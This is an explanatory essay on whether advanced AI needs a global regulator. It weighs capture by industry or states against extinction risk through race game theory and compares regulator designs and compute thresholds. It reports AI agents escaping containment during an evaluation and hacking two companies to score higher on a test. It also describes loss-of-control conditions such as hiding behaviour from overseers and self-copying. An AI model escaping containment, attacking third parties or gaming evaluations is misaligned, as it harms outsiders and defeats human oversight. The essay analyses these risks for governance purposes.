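# Does advanced AI need a global regulator? Regulatory capture weighed against extinction risk

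## What do people mean by a global regulator for AI?

A global regulator for AI would set binding rules for the most capable AI systems in every country able to build them. No such body exists. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and the heads of several AI companies have called for something like one, mostly because they think a sufficiently powerful system could kill everyone, wherever it was built. Opponents answer that an authority strong enough to prevent that would attract people who want to take it over. The two sides often use the same terms to mean different things, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

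### The systems and the danger

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose systems and their successors. General-purpose systems can write, program, analyse images and operate a computer, unlike software built for one job. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "advanced AI" in much the same way, for systems that are "highly capable and general purpose".

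Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, a higher bar than advanced AI. Definitions vary slightly. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", where AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across the board. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, describes AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The distinction affects a regulator's daily work, because advanced systems already exist to inspect, whereas a regulator of superintelligence alone could for now examine only attempts to build it.

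Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk is wider and also includes any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that never ends. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes the distinction in a footnote, which says that if people lost control of AI for good, the outcome might be extinction, but it might also be a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. (Lock-in is a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer reverse.) If a ruler took over a global regulator and used it to stay in power forever, humanity would not be extinct, but the result would still be an existential catastrophe. So anyone who argues that capture is worth accepting to avoid *existential* risk has to count permanent tyranny both as a possible result of capture and as one of the outcomes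 to be avoided. Someone who argues from extinction risk alone avoids that problem, but then has to say how bad the tyranny would be compared with extinction.

The usual account of how AI could kill everyone begins with loss of control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as general-purpose AI operating outside anyone's control, with control either extremely costly or impossible to regain. The report names three conditions. First, the system must have the relevant abilities, such as hiding its behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other machines. Second, it must tend to use them against people's intentions, which can arise by accident in training. One experimental agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to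 the old spot. Third, people must have deployed the system where it can do harm, for example with access to power grids or cloud computing. If a system far more capable than humans met all three conditions while pursuing something incompatible with human survival, people might have no way to correct it in time. AI could also kill everyone through misuse, where a human supplies the intent. A group or a government could use AI to design a weapon, most plausibly a pathogen, that spreads beyond anyone's power to stop it.

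Experts disagree about whether either story is realistic. Bengio and colleagues report that some find extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger first. They judged that current systems could not cause loss of control, but their evidence stopped in December 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The incident is decent evidence about containment, but whether such an escape could lead to human extinction is still a matter of inference.

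*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI because their competitors are doing so or because they trust it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. Most proposals for a global regulator are aimed at the active kind and at misuse. It's less clear what an inspector could do about the passive kind, since it can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

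### Five things called "global governance"

By autumn 2026 many people wanted some form of global AI governance, but their proposals differed, and only some could ever force anyone to comply. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists several: a "global standards body" (Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic), "a new global organization for AI" (Bill Gates), a framework convention (Singapore), and a set of global principles (the United Kingdom).

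Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international body might perform, which offer a good way to sort proposals for a global regulator. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing cutting-edge AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries to implement them, monitoring compliance (including through licences and audits), and controlling inputs such as chips, data and the models themselves. Most of the power to bind comes from monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, and a body that does neither can advise and persuade developers but cannot stop them.

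| Kind of body | Functions it performs | Model or proposal | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Builds consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | None |
| Standards forum | Sets standards, helps countries implement them | International Telecommunication Union | None of its own; governments can turn its standards into law |
| Regulator with licensing and inspection | Monitors compliance, may control inputs, usually sets standards too | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes, over states that accept its authority |
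| Treaty banning some development | Needs monitoring and probably control of inputs | A prohibition on superintelligence | Yes, over states that join |
| Joint international laboratory | Does safety research, may develop and share AI | CERN, the European physics laboratory | None over outsiders |

These categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. In aviation, for example, a standards body's rules are backed by indirect enforcement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes the technical rules for international flight and leaves national regulators to enforce them. But Ho and colleagues point out that states also refuse their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, so a country that ignores the rules can lose access to foreign airspace. They suggest that states could restrict imports of AI in the same way. This would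 put real pressure on a country that wants to sell AI abroad, but little on one that is building a system for its own army.

Monitoring also varies in how intrusive it is. In the mildest form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. In a stronger form, an outside body checks that each country has adopted proper regulations and sometimes that it enforces them. The most intrusive form would involve detecting and inspecting large data centres, partly on the model of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities. Ho and colleagues combine standard-setting and monitoring in one model, an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", but they treat monitoring as something it might do, so endorsing that organisation doesn't necessarily mean endorsing a global regulator.

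Their four models don't include a treaty that bans some AI development, although this has become one of the more popular ideas. The Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The call was launched in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that the United Kingdom first prohibit superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. A ban can be binding without creating a regulator, but it needs verification, the means by which the parties check that the others comply. Negotiators have often failed to agree on verification, and Ho and colleagues give the Biological Weapons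 Convention as an example.

The joint laboratory could take a modest or a drastic form. In the modest form, leading researchers share computers and work on safety while the companies carry on as before. In the drastic form, the main laboratories merge or route their research through a single international consortium that supplies models to the participating countries. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* attributes the original idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Such a laboratory would write no rules for outsiders, though it might not need to if it included all the leading developers.

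In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway called on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Biometric Update reported that twenty-two leaders had signed the call, without the United States or China. By the end of October, PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reported more than 30. Setting standards and convening states are functions of a forum, but "enabling verification" could mean either publishing test methods or sending inspectors into data centres. Until someone decides which, the call is compatible with both a global regulator and something much weaker.

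### Where the question came from, and two kinds of capture

In April 2023, Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, and Anka Reuel argued in *The Economist* for an international AI agency. Marcus raised the idea the following month at a US Senate hearing, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he supported it. On 22 May, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues published the post that became the debate's standard reference point. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence: an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

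The proposal covered only efforts above a threshold of capability or of resources such as training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and governments would follow. OpenAI also suggested a joint project run by major governments and an agreed limit on how fast AI capability may grow each year, so its post of about a page touched on at least three of the five kinds of arrangement. The company argued against trying to stop superintelligence outright, because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. It asked for strong public oversight of those in charge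 and admitted that it did not yet know how to design it.

Altman still seems to hold much the same view. In October 2026, The News International, citing a report in The Information, wrote that he had told staff he preferred a body like the IAEA to a merger of labs, and had called the dominance of one company "terrible". He reportedly added that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

Within weeks of the 2023 post, Marcus (2023) wrote in *Controlling AI* that he was "really, really worried" about regulatory capture, by which he meant governments making rules that entrench the incumbents and do too little for humanity. He had seen officials meet technology executives with few scientists present, and he expected that if the companies wrote the rules, the rules would be wrong. He thought Altman was at least partly sincere, but that this made little difference because Microsoft could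 use OpenAI's models and race ahead regardless of how Altman felt. The worry is still relevant. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese report, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up their own standards body and still arguing about whether it should test models itself or leave that to third parties.

Marcus's gloss fits one kind of capture. More generally, regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve a particular interest instead of the public it exists to protect. When it serves the companies it regulates, this is industry capture. An international regulator could also be captured by a state, with one government, a bloc or a ruler using it for their own ends. A regulator captured by industry would presumably be lenient with the largest developers and make it hard for newcomers to compete. One captured by a government could send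 inspectors into rival countries' data centres, or refuse those countries permission to train models while that government continued to train its own.

Much of the writing about the second fear opposes international authority as such. In *The UN Wants to Govern AI. It Can Barely Govern Itself*, the newsletter writer kolaking says the danger lies in "whichever authority gets to decide how it is used" and argues from Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance that governments do not give up the means to watch their citizens once they have built them. The essay is a polemic, and much of it argues against central planning in general. But its point about surveillance is a problem for anyone who wants a worldwide ban, given what OpenAI itself thought enforcing one would require. A proposal can also put one state in the lead from the start. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global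 US-led coalition on AI safety*, reported on one such plan, and the Chinese government might reasonably question whose interests that coalition would serve.

People who object that "bad actors" would take over a global regulator could mean chief executives or dictators. The distinction matters because moving power from companies to governments may protect against chief executives but help dictators.

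People dispute two separate claims. The first is that a global regulator is needed because national rules, shared standards and scientific advice would together leave too much extinction risk in place. The second is that the regulator's benefit in reducing extinction risk outweighs the harm it would do if a company or a government captured it, given how likely capture is. Marcus wanted an international agency and also feared capture, which is a coherent position. It is also coherent to think that even a captured regulator would be better than extinction, but doubt that the world needs one because some less dangerous arrangement would reduce the risk as much.

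## Why might national rules not be enough?

Advocates of a global regulator usually give one of three reasons why national rules would leave too much extinction risk in place. Harm from an AI system can cross borders, so one careless country endangers everyone. Strict rules may drive developers to lenient countries. And rivals who would all prefer to be careful may race anyway, because each expects the others to. People often treat these arguments as one, although they call for different kinds of regulator. Stopping a race requires authority over the rivals in it, while preventing every cross-border disaster requires authority over anyone able to cause one.

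### Harm that crosses borders

An AI system that can break into computers, copy itself or help someone design a pathogen could harm people in other countries. If such a system could kill everyone, strict rules in France would not protect the French from one built elsewhere. Every country's safety would depend partly on the least careful country able to build one, so the rules would have to cover every country with that ability.

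How well national rules work depends heavily on the countries that don't adopt them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries can build a dangerous system, and each has a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18%. If nine adopt rules that cut their own chance to 0.1% and the tenth changes nothing, the total falls to about 3%, most of it from the tenth country. Covering nine of the ten would therefore be well worth doing, even though the nine would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by the tenth. It would be worth much less if the tenth country had posed most of the risk from the start.

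The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how harm can spread beyond a developer. They also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and did all this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The New Indian Express' opinion column *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* calls the damage an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. The agents attacked third parties, so OpenAI's own customers would not discipline the company by taking their business elsewhere. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

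A botnet of that size would cross borders. But the July incident is weaker evidence for a global regulator than it looks, because OpenAI is an American company and the US government could have required it to contain its agents better. National rules would fail in the way this argument supposes only if some country can build dangerous systems and won't control them.

### Moving to a lenient country

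One argument is that companies can avoid strict national rules by relocating. Strict rules add delays and testing costs, so a company has a reason to move its training runs or headquarters to a country that demands less, and governments that want the investment have a reason to offer lighter rules. Governments with strict rules then relax them because companies have left or they fear companies will. A worldwide minimum standard would remove this incentive to move.

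The worry that companies will move to countries with looser rules is less convincing for the most capable AI than for taxes and pollution. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that only wealthy states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories would have the resources for the first superintelligence project. A company can register on a small island, but it can't easily find the chips and electricity there, and governments that control the chip supply can block exports.

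Governments can also restrict the companies directly. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The US government alone held back two of the world's leading developers. It's hard to see where either company could have moved to avoid this, though stricter or longer-lasting rules might still push a company abroad.

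Relocation would become a bigger problem if dangerous systems became cheap to build, because a lenient country would need much less infrastructure to attract a developer. Some developers wouldn't need to move. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, could make development harder to control. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with the American ones.

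### The race as a game

The argument from racing applies even if no country is reckless. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose between developing AI carefully and developing it quickly. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More trust wouldn't solve it, because A would go fast even if it were certain that B would be careful.

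An expected penalty above 1 could solve this by making care the better choice, because going fast gains each player exactly 1, whatever the other does. With an expected penalty of 1.5, for example, going fast against a careful rival is worth 2.5, while being careful is worth 3. Against a fast rival, going fast is worth 0.5 and being careful is worth 1. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a regulator that catches half of all violators would need a penalty above 2, and one that catches a fifth would need a penalty above 5.

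The penalty also has to fall on both players. If only A faces it, A becomes careful while B still goes fast, and A ends up with 1, the worst result in the table. This is the main reason to doubt that national rules are enough, but it applies only when the players live under different governments. American law covers two American companies racing each other. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. If he is right, Congress could stop much of the current race without any foreign government's consent. Amodei seems to agree. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to slow the pace, since it would cover even those that refuse to cooperate. A global regulator would be needed only for the remaining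 race between countries.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

Real racers choose how much safety to give up, and there may be more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

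If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in *n* for *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

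If μ (the importance of skill relative to skimping on safety) and *e* (the enmity between teams) are both 1, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A high μ also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

More surprisingly, giving teams more information can increase the risk. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is about the same if all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety if it sees that its nearest rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams, and mention agreements that would let teams escape the race altogether.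 But an inspector who told each government how close its rivals were could make things worse, unless the same agreement stopped the governments from acting on that information.

I would not read the percentages as forecasts.

The results of Armstrong and colleagues' model follow from simplifying assumptions, including that the first AI determines the whole outcome. Every team also draws its capability from the same range, so the model is more informative about close rivals than about countries that are far behind.

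### When both sides fear the same disaster

Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for a race to superintelligence. People who want to race already believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the system was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control. If the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

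A government that took these dangers seriously would prefer not to race, as long as its rival held back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They assign each side a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, but no longer to one that holds back.

The earlier table becomes a trust dilemma if fast development by either side exposes both to a large enough expected loss, *D*, from an uncontrolled AI. Going fast against a careful rival is then worth 4 − *D*, so A no longer wants to race alone once *D* is above 1. If B goes fast, however, A suffers *D* either way and still gains 1 by going fast too, assuming that a second racer adds no further danger. A should therefore be careful if it thinks the probability that B will be careful is above 1/*D*, which is 50% when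 *D* is 2 and 10% when *D* is 10. The more both sides fear losing control, the less confident each has to be that the other will be careful, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect verification could be enough.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the regulator has to be able to punish a superpower, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. In a trust dilemma, the regulator mainly has to show each side that the other is complying. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information, because an inspector could confirm that a country was obeying a limit without revealing how capable its systems were.

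Fear of extinction doesn't guarantee restraint, though. Katzke and Futerman imagine that American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If those leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. To change their minds, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

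Whether governments are in a trust dilemma therefore depends on what their leaders believe, and in 2026 American leaders mostly talked as if losing the race was the greater danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He seems to object to pausing alone, so an agreement binding China might answer his objection. But President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", The New Indian Express reports, and someone who thinks *D* is close to zero has no reason to hold back even if China does.

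*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest would lead two countries to a moratorium. As The New Indian Express summarises it, the model has four variables: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these, both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the country behind rushes to catch up. The last case ends if the country behind comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. If that's right, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing might slow the race more than export controls would.

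The winner's advantage may also be smaller than people assume. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slight lead in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. In the table, a careful country gets only 1 when its rival goes fast. If a country could survive falling somewhat behind, and that number were 2.5, racing would no longer be the best response to a rival that races. Much of the case for a global regulator depends on this number, which nobody has measured.

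### What the companies say they can't do alone

In July 2026, 1,224 staff at the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one count, the signatories made up about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

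The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, assessed the reasoning behind the letter. It found evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but less understanding of how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. It still recommended some preparation.

In September, Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but the other two steps depend on other companies and governments. Some forms of coordination between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult. Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake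 the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he supported tighter controls on chip sales to China.

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives a rough figure for the difference between companies slowing down alone and slowing down together. It calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation that would include speed limits. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes the details in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to improve future models. Without such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

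Häggström finds this indefensible. He calculates that even if six more generations of models separate Anthropic from the point of no return, 14 days for each would give humanity only 84 more days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do.

There is also reason to be sceptical when a company says it can't slow down alone, since the claim gives it an excuse to carry on. Altman said that OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face breach, so a leading company can evidently stop for a while. But the companies have shown that they won't accept a long delay while their rivals continue. US legislation could deal with that problem among American companies, but it wouldn't cover their Chinese rivals.

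### Who has to be covered?

A regulator may need to cover very few countries to stop the race. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and signed the letter, thinks the United States and China are "all you'd need to begin with", and that other countries would follow them. Katzke and Futerman treat the United States as uniquely well placed to build superintelligence and China as a possible competitor. A deal between two governments would be much simpler than a worldwide institution, though the two might not agree to one. It would also give other countries little say. The New Indian Express points out that every instrument for slowing China also slows a country in third place, such as India.

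A government with a large market can also regulate foreign companies without a treaty. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that sell their models there. This works on companies that want European customers, but it works less well on the danger the letter describes, because a company can use a model to automate its own research without selling it. The EU could in principle make access to its market depend on how a company behaves internally, but a military laboratory with no customers could ignore that condition.

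Other people would rather not have a single authority. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, have described a system of overlapping institutions, which might divide up work such as setting standards and reporting incidents. Nobody could take over the whole system by capturing one body. But in a prisoner's dilemma, somebody still has to impose the penalty on both players, and institutions without that power would leave them racing. Overlapping institutions look considerably better in a trust dilemma, where the players mainly need credible information.

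In a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer argues against global control of AI. The race game gives opponents like him a good argument. If careful countries obey the regulator and a fast one ignores it, the careful ones get a payoff of 1 and the fast one gets 4, so a regulator that is meant to be global but that only some countries obey could be worse for its members than having none. Advocates can reply that members might agree to restrain themselves only if everyone else does, but then the agreement is only as strong as their ability to detect violations.

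The argument from racing supports binding rules on the leading developers and their governments, which today probably means the United States and China. The argument from relocation supports covering the countries with enough chips and electricity to host a leading developer, along with whoever supplies them. Only the argument from cross-border harm could require rules that cover almost every country, and how soon depends on how quickly dangerous systems become cheap to build. As long as building one takes an enormous data centre, rules in a small group of countries could cover nearly all the risk. If a dangerous model could run on hardware that many countries already own, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not cover most potential builders.

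## What powers would the body hold, and could it detect violations?

To stop a race, a global body would have to check whether rivals were complying, and perhaps punish those that weren't. Proposals differ widely in how much power they would give it. One of the mildest would have officials check that each country has its own competent AI regulator. The strictest would place an American and a Chinese inspector in the data centre and require both to agree in writing before a large training run could begin.

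### Four designs

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. A country would be certified if its rules and enforcement met an international minimum. Members would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI had gone into making them, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Because punishing a trading partner is costly, governments usually prefer to leave it to others, so the organisation could also make imposing these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that didn't impose them would then lose its own certificate.

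The design covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in private companies and thought military arms control would take longer. A government could therefore run a dangerous project under its defence ministry and stay certified. The import ban may also be harder to apply now than it looked in 2023, because so many designers and programmers use AI that a customs officer would struggle to tell which goods contain uncertified AI.

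In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes a more powerful body, an idea originally aimed at the UK's 2023 AI safety summit. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most powerful systems. Everyone else would have to stay below a global cap on training compute. A company that wanted to train a model below the cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would have to convince a MAGIC-certified regulator that the model was safe. Miotti admits that experts don't yet know how to show this, so in practice the rule might ban these models too. He also wants governments to build a "kill switch", a tested procedure for ordering developers or cloud providers to halt a training run or withdraw a model. He imagines a drill in which officials have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

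The strictest design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, and a technical body under the council would do the daily work. The treaty would also restrict research, which the other designs mostly leave alone.

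Sam Altman's proposal is much looser. At the G7 summit in June 2026 he suggested an international forum on standards, which an OpenAI colleague described as a space for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that President Trump and his officials discussed a US-led effort on standards at the same meeting. In July, Altman wrote in the Financial Times that the United States would lead the forum, which would analyse the capabilities and risks of AI and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He modelled it on aviation standards and the IAEA, according to it-daily's *Global rules for artificial intelligence*.

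| Design | Who has to comply | What triggers control | Who inspects | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Countries, for civilian AI | Models capable enough to endanger public safety | The organisation checks countries, and national regulators check companies | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| MAGIC (Miotti) | Every developer in a member country | Training compute: 10²⁴ operations for the ban, a lower figure for regulation | MAGIC and the regulators it certifies | Shutdown of the project; export controls and sanctions for countries that don't join |
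| Treaty against superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Member countries and everyone in them, with possible action against outsiders | Training compute: 10²⁴ for the ban, 10²² for approval; any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | The technical body, and the United States and China separately | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage, military action |
| US-led forum (Altman) | Countries and companies that take part | Wanting access to the technology | Independent experts analyse capabilities and risks | Loss of access |

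Losing access to American models would hurt a country that depends on them, but would do much less to a country with strong models of its own. The most important such country is China, which a forum for democracies would presumably exclude anyway. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the executives' offer, but include governments and civil society in writing the standards and make them enforceable. Without such changes, Altman's forum is closer to a club with benefits for members than to a global regulator.

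### Why the thresholds count computing operations

A regulator would ideally restrict AI systems according to what they can do, but developers often learn this only after training them. Governments have therefore used training compute as a substitute, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Scher and colleagues also say they would rather limit capabilities if anyone could predict them. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

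Miotti would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as would Scher and colleagues. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used twenty times that much, by Belfield's figure of 2×10²⁵. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same compute. By comparison, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, only required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

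Their treaty also requires approval for any training run above 10²² operations and bans using more than 10²³ to further train a model that existed when the treaty took effect. Anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) must keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this last rule would affect very few individuals.

The number 16 follows from the other limits. At half their theoretical speed, using fast, low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations per second. They would need a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hobbyist therefore won't break the ban by accident, and someone trying to break it with a small cluster would need a long time.

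The limit on further training is easier to evade. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips reach that limit of 10²³ operations in about 73 days. Someone could therefore download a powerful, publicly released model and train it past the limit without owning enough chips to fall under the monitoring rule.

### One training run under the strictest rules

Suppose a company in Japan owns 10,000 H100-equivalents and wants to train a model with 5×10²³ FLOP, half the ban's threshold. At the speed assumed above, training would take about 14 hours, and getting permission would take longer than that.

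Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the Japanese government must register every large cluster in the country with the technical body, listing its location, its chips' types and serial numbers, and how the chips connect to one another. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. If the company buys new chips, monitors follow them from the factory to the data centre.

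Before the run, the company reports all of its training code and data and estimates the compute. The technical body's staff may examine these under supervision, and inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. During training, inspectors can watch through cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat parts of the computation to check whether the company described it truthfully. They can also ask for copies of the partly trained model, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

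Suppose an American satellite detects unusual heat from a warehouse in Japan that isn't on the country's register. The US government asks about it, and Japan has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer. If the answer isn't convincing, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice search of a suspected site. Japan must open the building within 24 hours, during which foreign officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. Each country must accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the council needs consensus to call one, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory.

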